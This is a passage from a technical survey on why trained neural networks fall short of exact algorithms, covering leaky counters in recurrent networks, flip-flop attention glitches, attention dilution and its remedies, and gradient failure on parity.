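with plus for an opening symbol and minus for a closing one. If $w=1$, it counts perfectly at every length. Suppose that training ends at $w=0.999$. After $n$ openings the cell holds $1+w+\dots+w^{n-1} = (1-w^n)/(1-w)$. The $n$ closings multiply this by $w^n$ and subtract the same sum again, which leaves

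$$-\frac{(1-w^n)^2}{1-w} \approx -n^2(1-w).$$

The approximation holds while $n(1-w)$ is small. The $n^2$ appears because each step loses a fraction $1-w$ of the count in the cell, and these counts add up to $n^2$ over the whole string. In the general error recursion, $L$ is about 1, but the new error per step grows with the input.

The network can distinguish a balanced string from one with an extra symbol only if the error stays below 0.5. The table gives the error for two values of the weight.

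| $n$ | Error with $w=0.999$ | Error with $w=0.99999$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 23 | 0.52 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 9.1 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 9.9 |

The first counter fails at $n=23$ and the second at $n=224$, so making the leak a hundred times smaller increases the length a counter can handle only about tenfold. To reach $n=1{,}000$, $w$ must be within about 0.0000005 of 1.

Two errors can also cancel at some lengths but not at others. If $w=0.999$ but each opening adds 1.01 instead of 1, the leak and the larger step almost exactly cancel at $n=10$, but at $n=100$ the cell ends at about $-8$ instead of 0. Training on strings near $n=10$ therefore provides little signal that either weight is wrong.

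### The exact conditions for counting

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, worked out which weights let a recurrent network count exactly. Their network is a single linear cell that multiplies its state by $U$ at every step, then adds $a$ for an opening bracket or $b$ for a closing one. Its final state should be 0 when a string has equally many of each, in any order, and nonzero otherwise. They proved that the cell meets this condition if and only if $U=1$ and $a/b=-1$.

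The proof needs only a few short strings. For "()" to end at 0, $b$ must equal $-Ua$, which is possible for any $U$. The strings "(())" and "()()" must also end at 0, and subtracting one condition from the other gives

$$b-a = U(b-a).$$

Either $U=1$, or $U=-1$ and $a=b$. The second case is ruled out because the cell would also end at 0 after "((". So strings of four brackets are enough to determine the weights if training forces the cell to exactly 0.

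El-Naggar and colleagues trained networks to classify strings of 2, 4 or 8 brackets, with ten runs for each length. In one version of the task, the network decided whether a string had more opening brackets than closing ones. In another, it decided whether the string had more opening brackets, more closing brackets or equal numbers of each. The table shows average accuracy on longer strings for the networks without a trainable bias, which is an extra constant added at every step.

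| Training length | Two classes, 20 brackets | Two classes, 50 brackets | Three classes, 20 brackets | Three classes, 50 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.2% | 69.0% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 94.8% | 89.3% | 79.5% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 96.9% | 92.7% | 94.4% | 85.7% |

Every network in the table classified its training strings perfectly, except some of the three-class networks trained on two brackets. When El-Naggar and colleagues inspected the weights, they found that training on longer strings brought the networks closer to the exact conditions, but the networks generally still did not meet them. Results varied a lot between runs. Among the three-class networks trained on eight brackets, the best scored 100% at 50 brackets and the worst 66.7%.

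In the two-class task the weights also erred in a consistent direction, with closing steps larger on average than opening steps. This is probably because balanced strings belong to the same class as strings with too many closings, so a larger closing step puts them further on the correct side of the decision boundary. For example, a network with $U=0.9$, $a=1$ and $b=-1.5$ classifies all four strings of two brackets correctly but misclassifies eleven openings followed by nine closings. The three-class networks did not show this bias.

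### How far trained LSTMs count

Most counting experiments use the *LSTM* (long short-term memory), a recurrent architecture from 1997. It keeps a memory cell

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t,$$

in which the forget gate $f_t$ plays the part of $w$, the input gate $i_t$ controls how much is added, and $g_t$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The network computes $f_t$ as $\sigma(x)$, the S-shaped function from the carry example, where $x$ depends on the weights and the current input. For large $x$ the leak $1-\sigma(x)$ is about $\exp(-x)$, so a leak of 0.0000005 requires an $x$ of about 14.5. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, $\sigma(x)$ rounds to exactly 1 once $x$ passes about 17. The ideal value is then a whole region, which gradient descent could in principle enter. But progress slows as the leak shrinks, just as it does for the lead of a correct token.

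Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can count without limit if its gates are pushed to their extreme values in this way. The *GRU*, a similar architecture with fewer gates, cannot count without limit because its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between $-1$ and 1, so the state always stays in that range.

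Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already trained LSTMs on such tasks in *LSTM Recurrent Networks Learn Simple Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages* (2001). They reported better results than earlier recurrent networks and believed theirs was the first to succeed on a context-sensitive language. That language was $a^nb^nc^n$, which requires two counters. They also looked inside the trained networks and found cells that counted up and down. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber, 2018) describes the procedure of training on every $n$ from 1 to some limit until the network gets all of them right, then testing on larger $n$.

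*Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, a follow-up by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, compared gradient descent with training by a Kalman filter, which treats the weights as unknown quantities to estimate. The filter updates them after every symbol using everything seen so far, whereas gradient descent uses only the current error.

| Experiment | Strings | Largest $n$ in training | Correct up to |
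|---|---|---|---|
| Gers and colleagues, gradient descent | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 10 | 28 on average, 52 at best |
| Same | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 40 | 500, the longest tested |
| Same, Kalman filter | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 10 | 10,000 in one run, the longest tested |
| Weiss and colleagues, gradient descent | $a^nb^n$ | 100 | 256 |
| Same | $a^nb^nc^n$ | 50 | 100 |

All of these LSTMs counted well beyond their training data, so gradient descent clearly found something close to the algorithm. But a much better counter could be learned from the same ten strings, of up to $n=10$. With one setting of the Kalman filter, the same architecture reached an average limit of 434, compared with 28 for gradient descent. The filter needs much more computation per update, though, and some runs never learned even the training strings.

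The networks of Weiss and colleagues failed as a slightly inaccurate counter would. Beyond $n=256$, the LSTM rejected $a^nb^n$ but for a while accepted strings with one b too many. Weiss and colleagues attribute this to gates that did not quite reach their extreme values, so that an a might add 0.99 while a b subtracts only 0.98. With those example values, the error would reach half a step at about $n=50$. If the real network also failed at half a step, its mismatch must have averaged less than about 0.002 per pair of a and b. The GRU failed inside its training range, accepting one b too many for $n$ above 38.

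A test on typical strings can miss such a fault. Weiss and colleagues also built a set of 1,000 random strings with $n$ up to about 200, most of them slightly unbalanced. The LSTM scored 100% on the $a^nb^n$ version.

The counter's limit can change considerably while the network trains. Suzgun and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which the largest $n$ that an LSTM handled rose and fell from one test to the next. The one-cell counter suggests why, since increasing its leak from 0.00001 to 0.0001 lowers the limit from 224 to 71 but raises the error at $n=10$ only from 0.001 to 0.01, which barely affects the training loss. Suzgun and colleagues found in their own experiments that a wider range of training lengths extended the limit, as did choosing the lengths uniformly or favouring both the shortest and the longest. Using more hidden units than the task requires made the limit steadier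 but did not necessarily raise it.

Nesting depth can matter more than string length. With $w=0.999$, a hundred opening brackets followed by a hundred closing ones leave an error of about 9, but a hundred repetitions of "()" leave only 0.09, because the count never rises above 1. *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022), by El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde, tested LSTMs and GRUs on strings that were all 2,000 tokens long, and both did better on those with shallower nesting. An external memory that stores whole symbols would avoid the drift, but training would then have to produce a controller that operates it correctly.

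### When the perfect counter does not minimise the loss

In the cases so far, training stops before it reaches the ideal weights. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that the usual training objectives would not lead to those weights anyway. They hand-built an LSTM with three hidden units that is correct on $a^nb^n$ for every $n$, and compared it with trained networks of the same size.

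Lan and colleagues generated their training strings at random. After each a, another a follows with probability 0.7, and otherwise the b's begin. At each step the network predicts the next symbol. They trained networks in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the starting weights and the methods for preventing overfitting, among other things. The best network was trained on strings with $n$ up to 21 and was correct up to $n=72$. At $n=73$ it began to accept strings with one b too few, and its counter fell slightly below zero near the end of the string, as a leaking counter would.

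Both networks had a loss of about 0.358 on the training data. A third network, trained without early stopping or other safeguards, reached 0.357. Despite its lower loss, it counted worse, predicting only 65% of the predictable symbols correctly on strings up to $n=1{,}500$, compared with 77% for the best trained network and 100% for the hand-built one.

This is possible because nobody can predict when the a's will end. The hand-built network always gives the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, but the frequencies in any finite sample differ a little from them. The longest training string had 21 a's, so a network that always predicts b after the twenty-first a does better on that sample than the perfect counter, for a reason unrelated to counting. If the loss covered only the predictable symbols, the perfect counter's loss would be almost zero and no network could improve on it noticeably. This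 part of the result applies to text with several possible continuations, but hardly to addition, where every digit of the answer is fixed.

*Regularisation* adds a penalty to the loss to discourage overfitting, usually the sum of the absolute values of the weights (L1) or of their squares (L2), multiplied by a coefficient. The hand-built LSTM uses weights of 127 and 254 to push its gates to the ends of their range, so both penalties are large. With a coefficient of 0.1, the lowest total loss that Lan and colleagues found in the region around it was 250 under L1 and 37,200 under L2, compared with 16.7 and 42.3 in the region around the best trained network. Under both penalties, they also found networks near the hand-built one that had a lower loss but worse test accuracy.

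The size of this gap depends on the chosen coefficient and weights. A coefficient of 0.1 makes the penalty far larger than the prediction loss, and smaller weights would also have saturated the gates. The direction of the effect depends less on these choices. As a gate approaches 1, the gradient of the prediction loss shrinks, while an L1 or L2 penalty keeps pushing the gate's weights toward zero, so the two balance at a point where the gate still leaks.

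Lan and colleagues propose a different penalty, based on the *minimum description length* principle. The best network $H$ for data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$|H| + |D:H|,$$

where $|H|$ is the number of bits needed to write down the network and $|D:H|$ the number needed to write down the data with the help of its predictions. They write each weight as a fraction and encode the numerator and denominator so that larger whole numbers take more bits. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits. By the same scheme 127 takes 19 bits and 0.937, or 937/1000, takes 43. An L2 penalty ranks the last two the other way round, charging about 16,000 for 127 and less than 1 for 0.937.

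Under this objective, where lower is better, the hand-built counter scores 3,920, the lowest score in the region Lan and colleagues examined around it. The lowest score in the region around the best trained network is 5,880. The comparison somewhat favors the hand-built network, because gradient descent leaves arbitrary digits in every weight, even where a simpler fraction might work as well. Lan and colleagues also searched only two-dimensional slices through the space of weights. They acknowledge that a network with a better score and worse counting could exist elsewhere, though they consider it unlikely.

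Gradient descent cannot easily minimise a description length, because the length jumps as a weight changes. A weight of 1/2 takes 9 bits, 501/1000 takes 41, and 3/5 takes 13. A small step away from 1/2 sharply increases the length, and the slope there can't be used to find a simple fraction further away, such as 3/5.

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) optimized the description-length objective with an evolutionary search rather than gradient descent. The search changes networks at random and keeps the better ones. It found small networks for $a^nb^n$, $a^nb^nc^n$, addition and other tasks, and the researchers could prove many of them correct on inputs of any length because the networks were so simple. Small networks, at least, can therefore learn exact counting from examples with a different objective and search method from those used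 in standard training.

### Numerical precision in a harder task

In a counter, a few weights must be extremely accurate. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, studied how accurate training can make a network on a purely numerical task, solving least-squares problems. The network receives a table of numbers $A$ and a list $b$, and has to find the $x$ that makes $Ax$ as close as possible to $b$. The standard algorithm starts from a guess for $x$ and repeatedly improves it by gradient descent. The network is supposed to learn this algorithm, so gradient descent is both the training method and the procedure to be learned.

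Transformers improved with depth at first, but gained almost nothing between 32 and 64 layers. Their mean squared error stopped falling at about $10^{-8}$, roughly a million times worse than 32-bit arithmetic allows. When Liu and colleagues made the target values ten times as large, the error of a 12-layer transformer grew by a factor of about $10^8$. Ordinary gradient descent handles the larger values well, so the transformer had evidently not learned gradient descent.

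The failure is partly due to the architecture. The algorithm multiplies numbers together, and Liu and colleagues proved that a single layer of ordinary attention cannot do this exactly. They then tried networks made only of additions and multiplications. With weights set by hand, such a network reached an error of about $10^{-13}$, and rounding errors did not build up noticeably even over 100 layers. But when they trained such networks on the whole problem in the usual way, they did no better than the transformers.

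To find out why, Liu and colleagues simplified the task to a single step of the algorithm. Even then the loss stopped falling, although the learning rate and the gradients had not reached zero. They traced this to the random samples in SGD. The gradients from different samples came to point in such different directions that their common part was too weak to reduce the loss further. This happened even though every least-squares problem in their data has one right answer, which might be expected to make the noise from sampling die away as the fit improves.

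Two changes to the training procedure reduced the error on a single step to about $10^{-13}$. The first lowered the learning rate while gradients from different samples agreed and raised it when they disagreed. The second replaced the updates with a running average of recent ones. A loop outside the network then repeated the learned step to solve whole problems with an error of about $10^{-12}$. The error stayed small partly because each correct step of the algorithm moves the guess closer to the solution and so shrinks errors left by earlier steps, which doesn't happen in a counter.

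A mean squared error of $10^{-8}$ corresponds to a typical error of 0.0001, and $10^{-13}$ to about 0.0000003. If its weight were off by these amounts, the one-cell counter would fail at about $n=71$ and $n=1{,}260$ respectively. The comparison is rough because the measured errors are in outputs, not weights, but it gives an idea of how much the better training helps.

The improvement did not extend to the full task. Liu and colleagues could train networks to perform up to four steps at once, with an error of about $10^{-10}$, but deeper networks did not train stably without components that reduced their precision. One of their two architectures also did almost as badly as the transformer on unfamiliar target values, and its estimates eventually diverged when the learned step was repeated.

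## Remembering one bit with attention

A recurrent network can hold a single bit the same way it holds a carry, which it can't do with an unbounded count. A transformer has no running state, so each time it uses the bit, it has to find the right earlier token and copy the bit from there. In a longer text, more tokens can draw attention away from the right one.

### The flip-flop task

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) built a test for this in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. Each string in the test is a series of instructions, each followed by a bit. The instruction w (write) stores its bit in memory, and i (ignore) leaves the memory unchanged. The bit after r (read) must equal the bit after the most recent w, so "w 0 i 1 i 1 r" continues with 0. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to predict the bits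 after r in strings of 256 instructions and 256 bits. The first instruction was always w and the last was always r. Of the others, 80% were ignores, 10% writes and 10% reads.

The test strings were as long as the training strings but had a different mix, with 98% ignores in the sparse set and 10% in the dense set. Any of them could have appeared in training, but most were extremely unlikely to. In sparse strings, the stored bit is often far away. A model can also copy it from an earlier read, so the hard cases are reads that directly follow a long run of ignores. Based on the stated frequencies, only about 50 of the four million reads in training follow 50 or more ignores, compared with nearly a third of the reads in the sparse test. Dense strings are hard because they contain about 115 writes, compared with about 26 in a training string, so many outdated bits are close to the right one.

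Liu and colleagues trained their main model, a transformer with six layers and 19 million weights, 500 times. On strings from the training distribution, nearly all their transformers made no errors on 26,508 reads. On the rare strings, most made occasional errors, and the error rate varied widely between runs and even between stages of one run. An LSTM with 133,000 weights and a twentieth of the training made no errors in any of 100 runs. This fits the earlier point about rounding, since even if the LSTM's cell lost 0.1% of its content at every symbol, it would keep 60% after 510 symbols, which is enough to distinguish a stored 1 from a stored $-1$.

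Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, ran the same test on four-layer transformers with various positional encodings. All scored 100% on strings like those in training. The table gives the percentage of rare strings on which they made no errors, averaged over four runs.

| Positional encoding | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 99.97% |
| Learned, by absolute position | 27.4% | 90.6% |
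| Learned, by distance | 41.2% | 70.5% |
| Rotary (common in large models) | 100% | 72.8% |
| Forget gate (fades with distance) | 100% | 93.4% |

Whole-string scores exaggerate the failures on dense strings because a dense string has about 115 reads and a sparse one has 3.5. If errors were independent, a score of 0.15% on dense strings would mean an error rate of about 5% per read, and the rotary model's 72.8% on sparse strings would mean about 9%.

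Liu and colleagues tested many remedies on transformers they trained themselves, 10,625 in all. Only adding sparse and dense strings to the training data came close to eliminating errors on both kinds. Six of 25 such runs made no detectable errors, but training on these strings removes the need to extrapolate to them. Training three or ten times as long on the original mix reduced errors on sparse strings and increased them on dense ones. Network size had no consistent effect. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero during training, and applying it to half the numbers representing the input tokens cut errors on sparse strings about a hundredfold. Penalizing spread-out attention also helped, and fixed positional encodings helped on dense strings.

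Expressivity is not the obstacle. Liu and colleagues hand-built a two-layer transformer that solves the task up to any chosen length $T$. Its first layer marks the bits that follow a w, and its second gives the token at position $j$ the score

$$c\,\big(\mathbf{1}[\text{marked}] + j/T\big),$$

so that the latest marked token scores highest. But neighbouring positions differ by only $c/T$, and attention settles on one of them only if $c$ grows roughly like $T\log T$. A longer limit therefore requires larger weights.

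### Attention dilution

The same problem arises without any reference to position. Suppose the right token's score exceeds those of $n-1$ equal distractors by $g$. Its share of the attention is

$$\frac{e^g}{e^g+n-1}.$$

| Tokens $n$ | Share at $g=10$ | Lead needed for a 90% share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 9.1 |
| 22,000 | 50% | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.0 |

The right token keeps its share only if its lead grows like $\log n$, by about 0.69 for each doubling of the length. This requirement is much milder than the counter's. Doubling the lead from 10 to 20 moves the 50% point from 22,000 tokens to almost 500 million.

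The model can still answer correctly when the right token gets a small share of the attention. Write the bits as $+1$ and $-1$, and suppose the distractors hold random bits. At a million tokens, the right token contributes 0.02 to the average, while the distractors together typically contribute only about 0.001 because they mostly cancel. If every distractor holds the opposite bit, the average has the wrong sign as soon as the right token's share drops below half. Liu and colleagues add that trained weights can make the ignored tokens contribute nothing, and a standard rescaling step in the transformer can then restore the weakened signal. In that case only other writes dilute the answer, which could explain some of the errors on dense strings.

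Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution is unavoidable in a broad class of transformers. If all scores lie between fixed limits $m$ and $M$, no token's share can exceed

$$\frac{1}{n}\exp\left(\frac{M-m}{\theta}\right),$$

where $\theta$ is the *temperature*, a number that divides the scores and is normally 1. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows. The rest of the proof shows that the scores do have fixed limits. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of starting points. Attention only averages, so it cannot leave the range of its inputs, and the other layers are continuous functions, which map bounded sets of this kind to bounded sets. The limits therefore hold for every layer and every length. The theorem doesn't cover positional encodings that add an unbounded penalty for distance, since those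 let nearby tokens keep a fixed share.

The spread $M-m$ determines whether the bound matters at realistic lengths. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two versions of Google's language model Gemma on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the smaller version, the average spread over attention heads (the units that each compute one set of attention shares) was 5.7. At that length, a head with that spread can give a single token at most about 7% of its attention. The largest spread was 14.8, which would allow a head to give one token half of its attention even with more than two million tokens. The low average isn't necessarily a fault, because a head that has to average many tokens doesn't need a large spread.

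They also trained a single head to pick out the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 70.1% at 512 and 12.4% at 16,384. Dilution may not explain the whole decline, because the largest items in a bigger set are also closer in value and so harder to rank.

Veličković and colleagues lower the temperature when attention is spread out, using a formula fitted to examples. This raised accuracy to 72.5% at 512 items and 14.0% at 16,384, without retraining the head. Setting the temperature to zero would give all the attention to the highest-scoring item, but that item is sometimes the wrong one. They call their method ad hoc and say that the theorem still applies to it.

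### Whether training sharpens attention

The bound holds for fixed weights, but weights change during training, and larger ones produce larger leads. In *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020) examined 104 checkpoints from the training of T5, a language model with 220 million weights. The norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grew in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, while the weights' relative sizes and signs stabilized. Merrill and colleagues also proved that if all weights keep growing at the same rate, the network's output on any given input approaches that of a *saturated* network, in which attention goes only to the highest-scoring token, or is split equally among tokens tied for the highest score.

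To measure how far this had gone, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 1,000 and compared the network's internal outputs before and after. On a scale where 1 means the outputs point in the same direction, T5 scored at least 0.9 in its final layer. RoBERTa, another language model, scored 0.65, and small transformers they trained reached 1.00. Weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero at every step, stopped the weights from growing only at unusually high settings.

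This is a serious reply to the dilution argument. Scores multiply queries by keys, so doubling both sets of weights turns a lead of 10 into 40 if the layer's inputs stay the same size. The right token then keeps half the attention at lengths up to about $2\times10^{17}$ tokens, instead of 22,000. But training stops at finite weights, and the proof covers one input at a time, so it does not guarantee that attention is sharp on inputs of every length at any single point in training. The measurements used sentences of at most 512 tokens. Veličković and colleagues also point out that once attention is sharp enough for the training data, the gradient that would increase the lead can vanish. Log loss slows training in this way whenever a prediction is confident.

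A saturated head can also attend to more than one token. In the small models, Merrill and colleagues found that most heads attended either to about one position or to nearly all of them. Heads that attend to nearly all positions can compute averages, which suits a task such as *majority*, deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. In theory, a one-layer transformer has a simple solution to this task. If its query and key weights are zero, every token receives equal attention, and the model can check whether the average exceeds 0.5.

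A small informal experiment from 2026 tested whether gradient descent finds this solution. The transformer had one layer and one head, represented each token by a single number, and had no positional encoding. Trained with Adam on strings of length 11, it scored 100% at length 301 in all ten runs. But none of the runs learned equal attention. Attention scores were about 0.55 between tokens of the same value and about $-0.55$ between tokens of different values, so each token attended about three times as strongly to tokens of its own value.

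These weights still generalise because the result depends on the proportion of ones, whatever the length of the string. Only the final threshold has to be more precise for longer strings, since the closest majority is 1/22 away from an even split at length 11 and 1/602 away at length 301. Gradient descent can thus reach a general solution other than the one theorists wrote down, and tests for a particular set of ideal weights can miss it.

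The result depended heavily on the training procedure. Plain SGD did no better than guessing with the same network. With 1,024 numbers per token, it levelled off at about 95% and did not generalise. AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, worked in small networks but failed in six of ten runs at the largest size. Training with saturated attention from the start succeeded in only five of ten runs, and in about nine of ten with 10,000 to 30,000 examples, again without settling on equal attention.

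Faulty labels also lowered accuracy. At even lengths, about 22% of random strings had no majority, and the experiment labelled them all 0. Average accuracy was 71% with these strings in the data and 96% without them. The experiment covers one easy task and a tiny network, with ten runs per setting. Majority also requires averaging rather than retrieval, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether training makes attention sharp enough for a flip-flop.

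### When sharp attention selects the wrong token

Liu and colleagues penalized spread-out attention, which made attention sharp but did not eliminate errors. In one example, a small model trained on strings of length 500 received a write followed by a long run of other tokens. Early positions attended to the write, but later positions attended to it less, and by the end almost all attention was on recent tokens that carried no information about the bit.

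Liu and colleagues traced one possible cause to the positional encoding. In a single layer that marks each position with a number proportional to its index, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ includes a term $a\,ij$, where $a$ depends on the weights. They proved that the layer can be right at every length only if $a=0$. If $a$ is positive, the term adds $aT^2$ to the score that a token at position $T$ gives itself, which eventually exceeds the score it gives to a write at the start. If $a$ is negative, a recent write eventually scores below an outdated one.

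The compounding argument's premise about ideal weights does hold here, since $a$ must take one exact value. If the write leads by 10 before this term is added, and we ignore the other effects of position, then with $a=0.00001$ the wrong token overtakes it at about $T=1{,}000$. Making $a$ a hundred times smaller extends the limit only to 10,000, the same tenfold gain as in the one-cell counter. Sharper attention does not help, because the wrong token has the higher score. A positional encoding whose scores contain no product of positions removes this particular weakness.

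A related difficulty is that if all writes of the same bit look alike to an attention head, it needs some way to prefer the latest. *Unique Hard Attention* (2025) shows that ordinary attention with fixed numerical precision can express no more than hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the earliest token. Hard attention that breaks ties in favour of the latest token can express more, including finding the most recent write. This may partly explain why encodings that favour recent tokens work well. The hand-built flip-flop transformer is consistent with this result because its precision has to increase with length. *PaTH Attention* (2025) likewise proves that two layers with its own positional encoding can solve the flip-flop task almost perfectly up to length $n$, using precision that grows like $\log n$.

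### Scaling the scores with length

If the lead has to grow like $\log n$, the architecture can supply the growth itself. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every score by $s\log n$, where $s$ is a trained number for each head. In the earlier example, the right token's share becomes

$$\frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg}+n-1}.$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches 1 if $g$ is greater than $1/s$, and 0 if $g$ is smaller. With $s=0.168$, a value that Nakanishi uses when adding the method to a trained model, the threshold is about 6. A lead of 10 is then enough to get over 99% of the attention at a thousand tokens and even more at a million. The region of ideal weights no longer shrinks with length, so approximate training can reach it.

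Nakanishi found evidence for the logarithm by training a model with 162 million weights on texts of 1,024 tokens and letting gradient descent learn a separate multiplier for every length. The learned multipliers closely followed $\log n$. Models with the logarithm built in could find a key piece of information fairly reliably in texts up to about ten times the training length.

The logarithm is not always the right rate, however. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found in a simplified model that $\log n$ is the critical rate. With less scaling, all tokens become alike, and with more, each token attends only to itself. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, proved that the right rate depends on how many competitors have scores close to the highest one. Different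 assumptions about these competitors give rates from $(\log n)^{1/2}$ to $(\log n)^2$. The flip-flop calculation assumes a fixed lead over all distractors, but there is no such lead when the task is to pick the largest item from an ever larger set.

Heads within one model also differ, and *AdaRoPE* (2026) argues for a separate scaling in each. In an ablation in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a constant multiplier of 1.5 improved retrieval from long texts, but one that grew logarithmically with position improved it further. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) identifies dilution as the cause of retrieval failures at the scale of a million tokens, and tests length-dependent scores and a preliminary selection of documents as remedies.

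### Giving irrelevant tokens no attention

Softmax gives every token some attention, and a different function can avoid this. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use $\alpha$-entmax, which turns a score $z_i$ into the share

$$\max\big(0,\ (\alpha-1)z_i-\tau\big)^{1/(\alpha-1)}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ makes the shares add up to 1, and any $\alpha$ above 1 can produce exact zeros. At $\alpha=2$, a token whose score is at least 1 higher than every other token's receives all the attention, however many distractors there are. The function is still continuous, and gradient descent can train it.

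A fixed threshold can also discard too much, because the spread of the scores tends to widen as tokens are added. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore combined $\alpha$-entmax with a length-dependent multiplier that each head learns. They trained their model on sequences of 64 tokens and tested it on a task of recalling which items belong together. It scored 95.3% at about 65,000 tokens, roughly a thousand times the training length, so it still had not learned the task exactly.

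Opper and colleagues' own method, threshold relative attention, removes every token whose score is not positive and measures distance by counting only the remaining tokens. If the head keeps only writes, the latest write is always at distance 1, however many ignores follow it. The method scored 100% on both the sparse and the dense flip-flop strings in all four runs. On a second task, copying strings made from ten different symbols, it trained on lengths up to 50 and then copied 98.2% of strings of length 200 to 300 without a mistake. The best of the eight other designs copied 3.5%.

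## Parity and multiplication: when the gradient does not lead to the algorithm

Parity is whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A program can compute it by keeping a single bit that starts at 0 and flips at every 1. This takes no more memory than a flip-flop, and rounding at every step can keep small errors in the bit from building up. In the counting and flip-flop tasks, training usually found a procedure that was close to the right one but not precise or sharp enough. On parity, models trained by gradient descent often do no better than guessing, even on strings of the length they were trained on.

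### Why a partly right guess earns no credit

Most of the theory concerns a version with a hidden rule. Someone picks a random subset of the $d$ positions in a bit string, and the label is the parity of the bits in that subset. The learner has to find the subset from random labeled strings. If the subset has 15 positions and the learner has found 14 of them, its answer is wrong whenever the missing bit is 1. This happens in half of all strings, so the learner does no better than random guessing. The parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that improves its guess in small steps gets no sign that it is close.

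Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $h$ be the target function and $p_w$ the network's output. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(p_w-h)^2$, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[p_w \nabla p_w] - \mathbb{E}[h\, \nabla p_w].$$

Only the last term depends on the target. For each weight, it measures how strongly $h$ correlates with the network's response to a change in that weight. The $2^d$ possible parities are uncorrelated with each other, and the squared correlations of any one function with all of them add up to no more than that function's own average square. Averaged over the possible targets, the squared size of the part of the gradient that distinguishes one target from another is therefore at most

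$$\frac{G^2}{2^d},$$

where $G^2$ is a bound on the average squared size of $\nabla p_w$. At $d=10$ this part is typically no larger than $G/32$, and at $d=30$ no larger than about $G/33{,}000$. A gradient averaged over $m$ random examples has sampling noise of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the signal stands out only after about a thousand examples at $d=10$ and a billion at $d=30$.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of $10d$ units, enough to express every parity. The accuracy they reached in a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew, and at about $d=30$ the networks did no better than guessing within a reasonable time. The bound holds for any architecture, including deeper or wider ones. Training fails because the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is the right one, not because of bad local minima.

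Other methods solve the task easily. Each labelled string gives a linear equation about the subset, in arithmetic where $1+1=0$, and slightly more than $d$ random strings are usually enough to identify the subset. A search over short programs would also find parity early. In *Provable limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2018) trained a network with three hidden layers on 1,000 images of 13 by 13 grids. Each square was black with probability one half, and each image was labelled by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. The network learned the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Linear algebra would almost certainly have found the exact rule from the same images, since there are only 169 unknowns.

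The rule in this experiment covers every square, so there is no hidden subset to find. But a fully connected network with random starting weights treats all positions alike, and Abbe and Sandon argue that this typically makes a fixed subset as hard to learn as a random one. A recurrent network is different because it applies the same weights to every bit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of a whole string. Training on short strings probably helps, because the signal is still strong at length 4 and a rule for updating one bit applies at every length.

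Abbe and Sandon also generalised the argument beyond parity. Their *cross-predictability* is the average squared correlation between two functions $F$ and $F'$ drawn at random from the class to be learned:

$$\mathbb{E}_{F,F'}\big(\mathbb{E}_X\,[F(X)\,F'(X)]\big)^2.$$

For parities of random subsets of $n$ bits, this quantity is $2^{-n}$. If each subset has exactly $k$ positions, it is one over the number of such subsets, which is 1 in 161,700 for 3 positions out of 100 and about 1 in 17 trillion for 10 out of 100. Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent with a little noise fails in any reasonable number of steps if this quantity shrinks faster than every fixed power of $1/n$. For parities, it does so whenever $k$ grows with $n$.

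They expect ordinary image recognition to be easier. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it was taken outdoors, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to compute something slightly related to that pixel, so gradient descent has a weak correlation to strengthen.

### What SGD can learn from a special start

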